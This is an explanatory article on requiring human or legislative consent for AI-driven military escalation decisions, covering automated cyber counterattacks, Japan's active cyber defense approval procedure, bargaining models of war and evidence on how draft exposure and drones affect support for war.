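# Human ratification requirements for AI-driven escalation decisions

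## What is a human ratification requirement?

A human ratification requirement is a rule under which an AI-driven step toward war, or toward a wider war, has no authority until a named person or body consents to it. Several countries already require their governments to ask parliament before sending troops abroad, an old constitutional practice that the proposal would adapt for decisions that software makes or shapes. Some supporters fear that a machine will make a mistake and no human will catch it. Others fear leaders who gain from a war while other people bear its burdens, and want those people to have a say.

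Cyber defenses that can strike back show why it matters who must consent. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a planned agency program called MonsterMind. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the software would have watched internet traffic for signs of an attack and fired back at foreign attackers without human involvement. The counterattack was new, although programs that only block hostile traffic had existed for decades, as the extract in Statewatch's *James Bamford interviews Edward Snowden* explains. Snowden worried that attackers often route their attacks through computers in innocent third countries. It is unclear how far the NSA got. The legal scholar Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, writes only that the agency reportedly developed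 such a system or at least tried to.

Suppose a system of this kind detects an attack on a power grid, traces it to a server in a neighboring country and disables the server. The neighbor did nothing wrong, because a third state had hijacked the server. The damage may also spread further than anyone intended. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Deeks cites, was willing to accept automated counterattacks but warned that one might accidentally crash an airplane. The neighbor now has a reason to retaliate. Should the counterattack have needed the consent of the technician on shift, the head of the agency, the president or the legislature?

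### Escalation decisions and ratifiers

An escalation decision is a choice to start a conflict, widen it, or move to a more destructive kind of force. In cyber operations, the edge of a country's own network is a reasonable boundary between decisions that escalate and those that don't. Many constitutions let the executive repel attacks without asking anyone, and Deeks thinks this power covers software that only fends off intruders inside its own network. A tool that reaches into someone else's system brings more risk of error and escalation.

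Some scholars doubt that cyber exchanges escalate much. Deeks cites two who observe that escalation has been rare, perhaps because a state that wants to retaliate may not have the right tool ready. She replies that automation could weaken this restraint. Software may get into an adversary's systems faster than human operators can, and officials can hardly signal their intentions during an operation they did not plan and may not know about.

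A ratification requirement is a rule that an escalation decision has no authority until a named person or body, called the ratifier, consents. If the ratifier stays silent, the action does not go ahead. A duty to consult is weaker, since a leader can listen and then act anyway, and a duty to notify is weaker still.

Japan has a working example, although its parliament did not write it with AI in mind. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026) reported that on October 1, 2026, the government started a program under which the police and the Self-Defense Forces hack into servers when they see signs of a cyberattack and neutralize the threat, for example by deleting harmful programs. In a Japanese television report, テレ朝NEWS's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026), a senior government figure compared this to an ability to strike enemy bases. The comparison is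 a fair reason to treat such an intrusion as a possible escalation decision, whatever its legal label.

*サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), a summary of the new laws by Japan's national cybersecurity office (国家サイバー統括室), describes the approval procedure. Officers need the approval of an independent commission before disabling a server. The prime minister appoints the commission's chair and four members with the consent of both houses of parliament. If the server may be abroad, officers must also consult the foreign minister beforehand. This will be the usual case, because 99.4% of the attack-related traffic that the national police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses. The commission is the ratifier, while the foreign minister has only a right to be consulted.

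As an exception, officers who have no time to obtain approval may act first and notify the commission promptly afterwards, and the commission can then issue recommendations. An expert witness on the bill, writing in SPF's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House*, expects Japan to fight a round-the-clock battle against foreign attackers. If that is right, officers may often lack the time to obtain approval, and a good part of the program could rely on notification instead.

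The remaining term, cost-bearers, means the people who would suffer a war's deaths, destruction and taxes. They include soldiers and their families, taxpayers, and anyone who lives near a target. Technology can change who is in this group. FPRI's *Military robotics might enable conflict while reducing costs* (2019) notes that every decision to put troops in harm's way has a political cost, and that autonomous weapons change the calculation. A war fought largely with machines may have few cost-bearers in the country that starts it and many in the country it attacks. National ratification rules give foreigners no vote, so even a generous rule leaves out some of the people with the most to lose.

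### What the AI does

Most debate about military AI concerns the choice of targets in a war already under way. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, consider the earlier decision of whether to fight at all and identify two ways AI can enter it. AI can give predictions and recommendations to human leaders, who make the final decision, or an automated defense can in effect start the war. Automated defense can usefully be divided into preset triggers and systems that select their own actions within limits, since the two pose different problems for a ratifier, which makes three roles in total.

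When AI is used for advice, a leader receives a forecast that an adversary is about to attack, perhaps with a recommended response, and then decides. Erskine and Miller report that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have tested machine learning for anticipating military aggression. The decision to be ratified is easy to identify, but the ratifier may be relying on the same forecast as the leader, in which case a second signature adds little independent judgment.

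In **action within delegated limits**, a commander hands over some authority before the crisis, a practice known as pre-delegation. For example, an uncrewed submarine's software might choose from a list of permitted responses within a set patrol area. If the submarine meets another country's uncrewed submarine, the two can react to each other in ways that neither commander foresaw, which could lead to a clash that nobody chose. The closest thing to an escalation decision would be the commander's earlier choice of limits.

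With an **automatic trigger**, someone sets a condition in advance, and the system uses force when its sensors indicate that the condition holds. The last human choice was to switch the system on, possibly years earlier and under a different government. MonsterMind, as Snowden described it, is an example.

Deeks stresses that autonomy is a matter of degree, so real systems will not always fit neatly into categories. She also notes that people ultimately control what software can do through its design and instructions. But they can set those limits without fully knowing what will happen within them, especially when one autonomous system confronts another.

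Armed forces were using AI in the advisory role in 2026. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon had used "a lot of" AI decision-support systems to plan strikes in the war in Iran. By his account, planners asked software which weapons suited which targets and had it assemble the plan of attack. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would make the Pentagon extend its rules on autonomous weapons to such planning tools. Planning a strike within an existing war can be an escalation decision, for example when the software recommends striking a new country or a kind of target that both sides had so far left alone.

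Military writers use three phrases for the human's role. With a human in the loop, a system cannot act until a human approves the specific action. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a human watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no human is in a position to approve or stop it.

A human ratifies each action only when they are in the loop. A supervisor on the loop can veto an action, but it proceeds if they don't object. US policy does not require a human in the loop. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, quoted by the Mitchell Institute (2024), covers weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including supervised weapons with an override. Its standard is that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a cyber exchange ends before the supervisor can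 read the screen, they can't use the override in time and are in practice out of the loop, even if they are formally on it.

### When the consent comes

A ratifier can consent before anyone deploys the system, before a specific action, or after the action, when consent is required to continue. The best timing depends on the kind of force.

Only consent given before deployment can cover an automatic trigger. It may be a standing authorization, in which a ratifier consents before a crisis to a defined class of actions, with limits. For example, a legislature might allow counterattacks against servers but forbid any that could affect hospitals. The weakness is that the ratifier must judge a crisis that has not happened yet, so the authorization's value depends on how well the ratifier anticipates that crisis when setting the limits.

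When a person must approve a specific action beforehand, they can examine the evidence for it, including which server is involved, who owns it, and how sure the analysts are. But this review takes time, and automated defenses exist largely because there may be no time for it.

Consent after the action works when the action begins a longer operation. Deeks explains that Germany's government may deploy forces without parliament when danger is imminent, but must then promptly seek its approval. The French government must inform the National Assembly within three days of intervening abroad, and needs its authorization to continue beyond four months. Even in these cases, late consent is a weaker check than the rules suggest. Deeks calls the introduction of troops a one-way ratchet, because legislators who vote to bring them home risk seeming unpatriotic. Withholding consent afterward also cannot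 stop an action that is irreversible, such as a nuclear launch.

Governments can combine these moments. In 2025, Japan's National Security Council (国家安全保障会議) adopted a guideline for intrusions into attacking servers, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針*. Under it, the Council first deliberates on a policy for responding to a campaign of attacks. The police or the Self-Defense Forces then take individual measures to the commission for approval, and the responsible ministers later report the results to the Council. Different people therefore review the overall policy and the individual measures. The final report only informs the Council and does not make further action depend on new approval.

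### Human control and consent by those who pay

Calls for "a human decision" on war can mean two things. One is human control, where a person rather than a machine makes the choice. This guards against machine error, such as a false alarm or a counterattack on the wrong country. The other is consent by the people who would die in the war or pay for it, given directly or through representatives who answer to them. This guards against a leader who understands the situation but wants war anyway because the leader would gain while others suffer. Theorists who model war as a bargaining failure treat this mismatch as a separate cause of war.

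Most current proposals concern human control. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that Congress set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force. Brookings' *Regulating the use of artificial intelligence (AI) on the battlefield* summarizes further options for Congress from Deeks. A statute could require officials to notify the president when a high-risk AI tool is in use, and perhaps require the president to approve or reject that use. It could also bar the president and the defense secretary from delegating authority to use military AI. These rules would name a ratifier, which is better than a vague promise of oversight. But the ratifier would be the president or a cabinet member, and the argument about cost-bearers is a reason to distrust leaders in particular. The 2024 statement by the United States and China on human control of nuclear use has the same gap, since one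 leader acting alone would satisfy it.

A procedure can also fail by having public consent but no human control. A legislature might, after a long public debate, authorize an automatic counterattack system. The voters' representatives would have consented, knowing that their constituents would bear the consequences. But if the system fired at the wrong country, no human would have looked at the evidence. Japan's procedure falls somewhere between the two failures. Expert commissioners judge each intrusion when there is time, so human control is fairly strong. The public's part is remote, since its representatives confirm the commissioners and the commission must only later tell parliament how many requests, approvals and after-the-fact notifications there were.

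The two aims also call for different people. Catching a false alarm takes technical skill and a source of information other than the system that raised it. Even then, approval may not be enough. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval might not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Restraining a leader who wants war takes independence from that leader and some exposure to the war's consequences. A duty officer may be good at spotting a spoofed address but unable to refuse a president. Legislators are better able to refuse, but most of them could not tell whether the address was spoofed.

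For a system like MonsterMind, human control would mean that an analyst confirms the source of an attack before the system strikes back. Consent by those who would bear the consequences would mean that a body answerable to voters had decided beforehand which countries the system may strike, and how hard. A government could adopt either rule without the other. If the attacker had hijacked a server in another country, neither rule would give a say to the people who depend on that server.

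## Why would consent from those who pay make war less likely?

Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that if citizens must consent before their state declares war, they "would be very cautious in commencing such a poor game". They would have to fight, pay for the war from their own resources, repair the damage, and carry a debt that further wars would keep them from ever paying off. Kant thought a ruler who treats the state as his property, by contrast, gives up nothing, not even his banquets or hunting, so he can declare war for trivial reasons and leave the diplomats to justify it.

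Kant wanted representative government with the legislature separate from the executive, and he regarded direct democracy as a form of despotism, so an elected assembly's vote on war is closer to his scheme than a referendum is.

His argument is incomplete, though. A ruler who suffers nothing from war may still prefer to get what he wants without fighting, because his army could lose. A neighbor who would probably lose has good reason to offer him something in advance. To show that consent prevents wars, one has to explain why the two wouldn't make a deal without it.

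### War as a failed bargain

The standard treatment of why states go to war comes from the political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, his approach has since displaced an older view in widely used textbooks, which held that states go to war because they want something enough to accept the losses. Fearon objects that wanting something does not explain fighting for it. War destroys lives and property, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division they end up with.

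In his model, states A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory. A's share runs from 0 to 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and otherwise B does. War also causes losses of c_A for A and c_B for B, in the same units as the prize. A can therefore expect p − c_A from a war and won't accept a smaller share. B can expect 1 − p − c_B, so the most it will let A have is p + c_B. Both sides prefer any division between p − c_A and p + c_B to war, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it exists as long as war causes any losses.

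Military strength moves the range without changing its width. If A is stronger, it should get better terms, but its strength alone gives neither side a reason to fight.

Fearon needs three assumptions for this result: there is some true probability that A would win, neither leader enjoys risk for its own sake, and the prize is divisible. He thinks the last assumption usually holds, because states can add money or other issues to a deal. In 1898, for example, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

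Fearon deliberately excluded the leaders who worried Kant from his analysis, though he called such cases "very important empirically". These leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer. Fearon also observed that even leaders who suffer nothing from war would prefer some deals to fighting if they dislike risk. Indifference to other people's suffering therefore explains a war only if something else about the leader's position makes fighting attractive.

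### Political bias

In 2007, Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, gave an account of what that might be. They look at the pivotal decision-maker, the person whose choice settles whether a country fights, who could be a monarch, a president or the median voter. Let a be the fraction of the country's wealth that this person controls, and so has at risk, and let a′ be the fraction of the spoils that this person would receive. Political bias is the ratio

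B = a′ / a

A king who owns a tenth of the country and would keep three tenths of any conquest has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 is unbiased and weighs gains against losses as the whole country would. Wealth also stands for things such as glory, power for generals, a better chance of reelection, and favors to friendly companies. Bias can fall below 1, for example when a president expects a defeat to end their time in office.

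A leader with a bias above 1 is more willing to risk war, because they value a gain more than they mind an equal loss. In the model, war costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, and the winner takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. Suppose the countries are equally rich, with C at 0.1 and G at 0.4. If the other side offers nothing, the formulas imply that an unbiased leader attacks only if the chance of winning is above 62.5%, while a leader with a bias of 3 attacks if it is above about 31%. Biased leaders should therefore start more wars that they lose. Jackson and Morelli think this could explain why democracies tend to win their wars against autocracies, if democratic leaders are less biased.

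The threatened country can try to buy the attacker off with money, territory or some other concession. Call the would-be attacker j and its target i. If j's leader wants to fight, no payment can prevent the war when

C/G < (1 − p)(BᵢBⱼ − 1) / (1 + Bⱼwᵢ/wⱼ)

where p is j's chance of winning and w is each country's wealth. This version of the condition assumes that j would keep its word after taking the payment.

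The left side is the cost of war relative to what the winner takes, and the right side rises with either leader's bias. If both leaders are unbiased, the right side is zero. War always costs something, so the inequality cannot hold, and some payment will always avert the war. Jackson and Morelli call this "unbiased peace". With the numbers above and even odds, C/G is 0.25. If both leaders have a bias of 3, the right side is 1, and they go to war. If the attacker has a bias of 3 and the target's leader is unbiased, the right side is exactly 0.25, and a payment of 10 from the target's wealth of 100 is just enough to keep the peace.

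A ratification requirement changes who has the deciding say, and its effect depends on that person's bias. Requiring a general to sign off on a machine's recommendation adds a human but may leave the bias as high as before.

Jackson and Morelli offer unbiased peace as a reason why democracies rarely fight each other. Lake and Wan instead favor the explanation that open political systems give foreign governments better information. If low bias keeps the peace, a small committee meeting in secret could be a good ratifier, as long as its members would share the war's burdens. But its secrecy would remove much of the benefit if peace depends on openness.

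### A worked example

This simpler example only illustrates what a ratifier does. Costs and private gains are fixed sums, rather than proportions of wealth as in the 2007 model, and for now nobody doubts the odds or the other side's promises.

In Fearon's example, two states, A and B, are dividing 100. If they fight, each has a 0.5 probability of winning the whole 100, and the war costs each population 20. If the leaders count all the costs, war is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each side, so A accepts any share of at least 30 and B concedes up to 70.

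Suppose each leader counts only a tenth of the costs. War is then worth 48 to each of them, and the range shrinks to between 48 and 52. If each overrates their own chances by three percentage points, A's leader demands at least 51, but B's will concede at most 49, so they can't make a deal. Leaders who counted every cost would still have a range from 33 to 67 after making the same mistake.

Now suppose each leader also gains 5 from fighting, perhaps in popularity or in control over the army. A's leader now needs at least 50 − 2 + 5 = 53, but B's leader will concede at most 47, so no deal is acceptable to both. Game Theory 101's *Bargaining and Leaders* explains that a leader's personal benefits have the same effect as lowering the cost of war, and that large enough benefits eliminate the bargaining range.

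The gain of 5 is an assumption. In *Diversionary Incentives, Rally Effects, and Crisis Bargaining*, Arena and Bak (2015) wrote that there was not yet strong evidence for one popular version of it, in which vulnerable leaders start conflicts so that the public will rally behind them. Leaders may gain from war in other ways, but a ratifier helps less if most leaders gain little.

Suppose A then adopts a ratification requirement, and its ratifier bears the full cost of war. War is worth 30 to the ratifier, so the ratifier will refuse to fight if B offers 30 or more. B's leader is as biased as before but will still concede up to 47, so any share from 30 to 47 settles the dispute peacefully. A's leader would rather fight than accept any of these shares, but can no longer go to war without the ratifier's consent.

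This peace may leave A's citizens no better off than if they had fought. B's leader can work out that A will not fight over an offer of 30. If B can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can offer exactly 30 and keep everything saved by avoiding war. A could still fight over worse terms, since the ratifier would consent to war at an offer of 29.

Finally, suppose machines replace most of A's soldiers, so that A's losses fall from 20 to 2. The ratifier still counts every loss but now accepts war at any offer below 48. B's leader offers at most 47, so war breaks out again, even though nobody has weakened the requirement or misled the ratifier. With these numbers, the veto no longer prevents war once A's expected losses fall below 3. B's people still stand to lose 20, but they have no vote in A, and their own leader counts only a tenth of that loss.

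A second ratifier, in B, would restore peace. B's people would let A have up to 70 to avoid a war, so both sides would accept any share from 48 to 70. Even if machines cut B's losses to 2 as well, a range from 48 to 52 would remain. The range is as wide as the two populations' combined losses when each side has a ratifier who bears the losses of war. If only one side has such a ratifier, the other leader's private gain can still eliminate the range.

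| Situation | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders count all costs | 30 | 70 | Deal possible |
| Leaders count a tenth of the costs | 48 | 52 | Deal possible |
| Leaders also gain 5 from fighting | 53 | 47 | War |
| Ratifier in A, who would lose 20 | 30 | 47 | Deal possible |
| Machines cut A's losses to 2 | 48 | 47 | War |
| Ratifier in B as well, who would lose 20 | 48 | 70 | Deal possible |

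Whether real voters respond to falling casualties as this ratifier does is a question for surveys and experiments.

### When a ratifier makes a difference

The veto prevents war in the example because the ratifier would bear the losses, knows what they would be, is free to refuse, and gets to decide in time. If any one of these conditions is missing, the war can still happen.

A ratifier who bore only a tenth of A's original losses would accept war rather than a settlement below 48, so the veto would be useless, even if that person had nothing to gain from fighting. But the ratifier need not bear all the losses. One who bore 15% would settle for 47, which B's leader would be just willing to concede. Governments can also shift the costs of war onto others without using machines. Kant wanted states to stop borrowing for war, because easy credit makes war easier to start and the eventual bankruptcy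 harms other states too. James Madison, in *Madison on Universal and Perpetual Peace*, a 1792 newspaper essay, proposed that each generation pay for its own wars, because borrowing lets one generation fight a war and leave much of the bill to later ones.

Madison also wanted war taxes to include some that "keep the people awake", since a tax hidden in other payments lets people ignore how the government is using their money. In the example, a ratifier who wrongly expects to lose 2 will vote the same way as one who really would lose 2. The ratifier needs accurate odds too. If advisers say that A has a 70% chance of winning when the truth is 50%, war seems to be worth 50, which is more than B's leader will concede. An AI forecast could supply the wrong figure as easily as a general could. The ratifier also has to know what the other side is offering. A leader who conceals an offer of 40 can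 make war look like the only way to get anything.

A ratifier's freedom to refuse depends partly on what happens to them afterwards. If refusing would hurt the ratifier as much as losing 20, they would accept war at any offer below 50. A junior officer who must countersign a commander's order may be in this position. A refusal must also bind the leader, because otherwise the vote is only advisory.

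The timing of consent matters because peace cannot prevent losses already suffered. Suppose A's leader attacks first and asks for consent after A has suffered 15 of its expected 20 in losses. Only 5 remain, so if the odds are unchanged, carrying on is worth 45. A ratifier who would have accepted an offer of 40 before the war now votes to continue it, even though the ratifier's preferences have not changed. This is another reason to doubt rules that let a government act first and seek approval later.

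### What a veto cannot fix

*The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) surveys five reasons why bargaining fails. Requiring consent from the people who would bear the burden of a war directly addresses one of them, a mismatch between leaders and their populations. It does much less about private information, promises that nobody can enforce, prizes that nobody can divide, and disputes among so many parties that some group can always block an agreement. A badly designed requirement could even make disputes with many parties harder to settle, because a ratifier with power to reject settlements as well as wars would be one more party able to block a deal. The veto should therefore cover only the use of force.

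In their example of private information, war can happen even though no leader is biased. B does not know whether A is strong, with a 3/4 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 1/4 chance, and thinks the two equally likely. The prize is still worth 100, war still costs each side 20, and everyone counts every cost. A strong A expects 55 from war, so B can be sure of peace only by offering 55 and keeping 45. A weak A would settle for 5. If B offers 5, it keeps 95 when A is weak, but when A is strong they fight and B expects only 5. That averages 50, so B does better by offering 5, even though this leads to war half the time. A ratifier in a strong A would approve that war, since A expects 55 from fighting and was offered only 5.

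B can't learn how strong A is by asking, because a weak A would claim to be strong. Fearon's account of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows the difficulty. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan and refused real compromises over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff, who had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew his own army better than the Russians did, put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan would have achieved little by announcing that its army was good, because the Russians had no reason to believe it. A Russian parliament with a veto would probably have heard the same confident estimate as the Tsar.

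Consent may not prevent a war that starts because one state cannot trust another's promises. Suppose A is growing stronger and promises to keep treating B fairly. A will be able to demand more later, and no court can enforce the promise, so B may prefer to fight now while its chances are even. B's citizens could know everything they would lose in such a war and still vote for it. A veto in A would only partly reassure B, because it could stop A's leader from attacking for private reasons, but A's ratifier might still approve a later war if B refused terms that matched A's new strength. Disputes over things that cannot be divided may also belong here, since Powell (2006) argues that they are really commitment problems.

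Consent can help in some of these cases. In one of Jackson and Morelli's 2007 examples, the aggressor's leader has a bias of 4 and may attack even after taking a payment. He stays at peace after a payment of 8, which leaves the odds almost even, but attacks after a payment of 10, which strengthens his country enough to raise its chance of winning to 75%. By the same formulas, an unbiased ratifier in his country would refuse the war after either payment. But Jackson and Morelli find that even two unbiased countries can go to war when neither can rely on the other's word, depending on how strongly wealth affects the odds of winning.

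A veto also does not restrain a public that wants war. Madison distinguished wars that flow from "the mere will of the government" from wars that society itself wants, which he thought were harder to prevent. His remedies were constitutional rules that could outlast a passing mood and taxes that made each generation pay for its own wars. These can slow an angry public but cannot make it value peace. Bargaining theory has a related weakness because it assumes people weigh the losses from war sensibly. Lake and Wan call doubts about the rationality of decision-makers its major challenge. Jackson and Morelli concede that the theory does not cover people who fight purely for revenge or who believe they are carrying out a divine command, though they consider wars of revenge rare.

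Citizens who don't want war may still want an aggressive leader. In the 2007 model with C at 0.1 and G at 0.4, suppose that each country can choose a leader with a bias of either 1 (unbiased) or 3 (a hawk). If only one country chooses a hawk, it collects a payment of 10, but if both do, they fight. When Jackson and Morelli make the spoils of war uncertain, a country may choose a hawk knowing that sometimes no acceptable payment will exist and war will follow. A ratifier could block that war. But the other side pays only because it believes the hawk can attack, and an unbiased ratifier would remove that threat. Citizens who understand this may prefer not to have the veto.

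## Do people oppose wars they expect to pay for, and do machines change that?

In the bargaining example, a ratifier who would bear a war's losses accepts a settlement that a sheltered leader would reject. Researchers can't easily check whether real people behave this way, because those who would suffer most from a war usually differ from everyone else in other ways. Soldiers' families, for instance, may hold stronger views on national defense than their neighbors. A fair test requires that the burden fall on people nearly at random.

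### Legislators with sons of draft age

*No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2017) uses the sex of legislators' children to test whether personal stakes affect votes on conscription. It covers votes in the US Congress between 1917 and 1974, a period that includes both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. The army drafted only men, so a legislator with a 22-year-old son had more to lose from a draft than one with a 22-year-old daughter.

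The main comparison covers 103 roll-call votes and 1,427 legislators who had at least one child of draft age. On average, these legislators supported conscription 58% of the time. Having a draft-age son lowered support by 7 to 11 percentage points, depending on which other factors the researchers held constant. For comparison, belonging to the president's party was associated with an increase of about 11 points.

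Legislators whose only son had just passed the draft's upper age limit were 18.8 percentage points more likely to vote for conscription than those whose only son was just below it. There was no such jump for daughters. McGuirk and colleagues also followed legislators over time and found that they were about 12.5 points more likely to support the draft a year after their youngest son passed the age limit than a year before, though this estimate is less precise.

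Legislators' opposition to the draft faded once their own sons were safe, which McGuirk and colleagues attribute to self-interest. If the legislators had opposed the draft because they had learned how much harm it does, they would presumably have gone on opposing it for the sake of other people's sons. The finding supports the theory that people resist wars whose burdens they would bear. It is also evidence against expecting elected representatives to feel their constituents' losses as their own.

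Even a small risk was enough to sway votes. The researchers estimate that a man who registered for the draft had about a 0.2% chance of dying in battle, although he also risked injury and lost years. They calculate that if every legislator had had a child at risk, the pro-draft side would have lost 30 of the 88 votes it won, including the Senate's 1971 vote against a complete withdrawal from Southeast Asia.

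However, most of these votes were about how to raise an army, and few were about whether to fight. On votes unrelated to the draft, legislators with draft-age sons sided with well-known foreign policy hawks as often as other legislators did. The two groups therefore seem to have had similar politics, which makes the comparison more credible. But some of those with draft-age sons may have supported a war as long as other people's sons fought it. Even legislators with draft-age sons voted for conscription 56% of the time.

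### Drafts, lotteries and taxes

Ordinary citizens also seem to dislike wars in which they might have to serve. In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) ran a survey experiment on how a draft affects whether Americans think a war is worth fighting. They found "strong support for the argument that conscription decreases mass support for war" (quoted in The National Interest's *News Flash*, 2011), and the result held up when they repeated the test.

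The effect may depend on the respondent's party. Kriner and Shen (2016), in *Conscription, Inequality, and Partisan Support for War*, asked Americans about defending South Korea. The prospect of a draft significantly reduced support among Democrats but had no effect on Republicans. Democrats also objected less if the draft would spread the sacrifice more equally. Self-interest alone does not explain this, because a fairer draft can still take one's own child. If legislators must ratify escalation, their party might therefore matter as much as their exposure to the war.

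The Vietnam draft lotteries randomly exposed men to the real risk that these experiments asked people to imagine. On December 1, 1969, officials drew birth dates to decide the order in which the army would call men up, and it eventually took those with numbers up to 195. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker 2011) examined 260 men first surveyed in high school in 1965. By 1973, college-bound men with low numbers were more dovish than those with high ones, and more likely to report voting for George McGovern, the antiwar candidate in 1972. The lottery made no detectable difference to men who had not been college-bound. Students had previously been able to postpone service, so a low number may have shocked them more.

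Other studies of the draft lottery had mixed results. The supplement to *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites' Racial Attitudes* (Green and Hyman-Metzger, 2024) describes a survey of 493 students at three Illinois universities, in which men at greater risk of being drafted were more in favor of a rapid withdrawal from Vietnam. It also reports that in samples of 232 and 588 at Northwestern University, men with safer numbers were more in favor of a rapid withdrawal, and draft risk had no effect on willingness to sign an antiwar petition. A man who may have to fight has a motive to believe that the war is worthwhile, which could offset some of his reluctance.

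Any effect may also wear off. Erikson and Stoker found that the lottery still influenced views of the Vietnam War in 1997, but that its effect on men's general dovishness had diminished. In *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes*, Green, Davenport and Hanson (2018) surveyed men from the lottery years in 2014–2016 and found no appreciable effect of draft risk on a wide range of political attitudes. These findings, along with the votes of legislators whose sons had grown too old to serve, suggest that a ratifier needs something to lose when the decision is made, and that having once faced a draft is a poor substitute.

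Governments can hide a war's financial cost more easily than its deaths. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argued in *Taxing Wars* (2018) that American leaders have moved from war taxes to borrowing, and that voters who don't feel the cost hold them less accountable. In *Borrowing Support for War* (2017), Gustavo Flores-Macías and Kreps reported survey experiments in the United States and Britain in which people were less willing to support a war funded by taxes than one funded by debt. The respondents only read about the tax, so the experiments measure their reaction to a visible bill but give little evidence of how long that reaction would last. Still, the results fit Madison's view that a war tax should be noticeable.

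If drafts turn people against war, countries that have them should start fewer wars. Margulies, in *Drafting restraint*, notes that earlier research gives little evidence of this. He also points out that statistical tests usually treat all conscription as alike, as though any draft were enough to restrain a government. Some drafts take most young men, while others take very few. Countries that expect to fight are also more likely to have a draft, and a draft gives a leader a large army at low wages. Many conscripts' parents also cannot vote their governments out. Their reluctance prevents a war only if someone who shares it can refuse consent.

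### When voters want the war

People consider more than what they personally stand to lose in a war. *Do Soldiers Get a Say?*, a study of four democracies, cites research showing that the stakes of a conflict and the likelihood of victory also shape public support for military force. A ratifier who expects heavy losses may still consent if defeat would be worse, or if victory looks certain.

An attack can change opinion within days. President George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup's polls rose from 51% in early September 2001 to 90% two weeks later, after the September 11 attacks. People who expected a war rallied behind the leader who would fight it. Approving of a president is not the same as consenting to a particular war, but a legislator would have found it hard to refuse such a popular president.

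Congress's record on the draft shows that elections can work against restraint. McGuirk and colleagues found that during the First World War, senators facing reelection were more likely than other senators to support conscription. Legislators with draft-age sons were significantly less likely to win reelection. The draft was fairly popular at the time, which the researchers think was partly due to government propaganda and censorship. By the Cold War, senators facing reelection had become less likely than others to support conscription. An upcoming election therefore makes a ratifier more responsive to the public, whether or not the public wants peace.

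Voters can also punish a leader for backing down. In survey experiments that the political scientist Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then did nothing than of one who had stayed out from the start. If a president makes a threat before asking the legislature for consent, a refusal will make the country look as though it has broken its word, and some legislators may vote for war to avoid that. They would be freer to refuse if the president had to ask before making the threat.

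Most Americans also have little personal stake in their country's wars. The president's authority to draft men expired in 1973. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty in a population of more than 330 million, so few voters or legislators have a child in the armed forces. When the government borrows to pay for a small war abroad, an ordinary voter may notice little change. Many Americans were already close to the position of the sheltered ratifier in the bargaining example before machines replaced any soldiers.

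### When machines replace soldiers

In 1995, Bosnian Serb forces shot down the American pilot Scott O'Grady, who evaded capture for six days. His rescue was a major news story. That August the United States lost a Predator drone over Bosnia, and hardly anyone noticed. The argument that unmanned systems make war politically easier starts from this difference. If the public reacts mainly to its own side's deaths, a leader who fights with machines can go to war more often without losing public support.

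Gartzke (2019) argues in *Blood and robots* that governments have traditionally needed to build political support before putting soldiers in danger, but that remotely operated weapons let them start or widen a conflict with little internal debate. He therefore expects countries with these weapons to use force more often. He also expects these conflicts to be less decisive. A country that risks only machines does not show its opponent that it cares enough to suffer for its aims, so a determined opponent has reason to hold out.

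Early survey experiments seemed to confirm that drones make force more acceptable. James Igoe Walsh described one from 2012 in a guest post for The American Prospect. Participants read about a military operation, with versions that mentioned a high risk of failure, military casualties or civilian casualties. The prospect of military casualties reduced support, and using drones instead of soldiers to avoid them raised it noticeably. Civilian casualties reduced support the most, which surprised Walsh. The participants were not a random sample of the public, so the effects may differ in size among Americans in general.

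A later replication found no drone effect once it corrected for participants' assumptions about the mission. People who read about a drone strike may imagine a different mission from people who read about ground troops, such as one especially dangerous for soldiers, so the imagined mission rather than the weapon could explain any gap in support. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, repeated and extended earlier work by Walsh and Marcus Schulzke in three experiments. This time they led participants to believe that the weather had determined whether the military used drones or troops. Support for the attack did not differ between the two groups.

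This is good evidence that earlier experiments overstated the effect, but it doesn't refute the wider argument, because real governments don't choose between drones and troops according to the weather. A government with drones may propose attacks that it would not have considered if soldiers had to carry them out, so the number of attacks could grow even if the public judged each one as strictly as before. American drone strikes in Pakistan rose from at most four a year before 2008 to about 120 in 2010, although the United States was not officially at war there. A president would probably have ordered far fewer of those attacks if they had required troops, though nobody can know how many.

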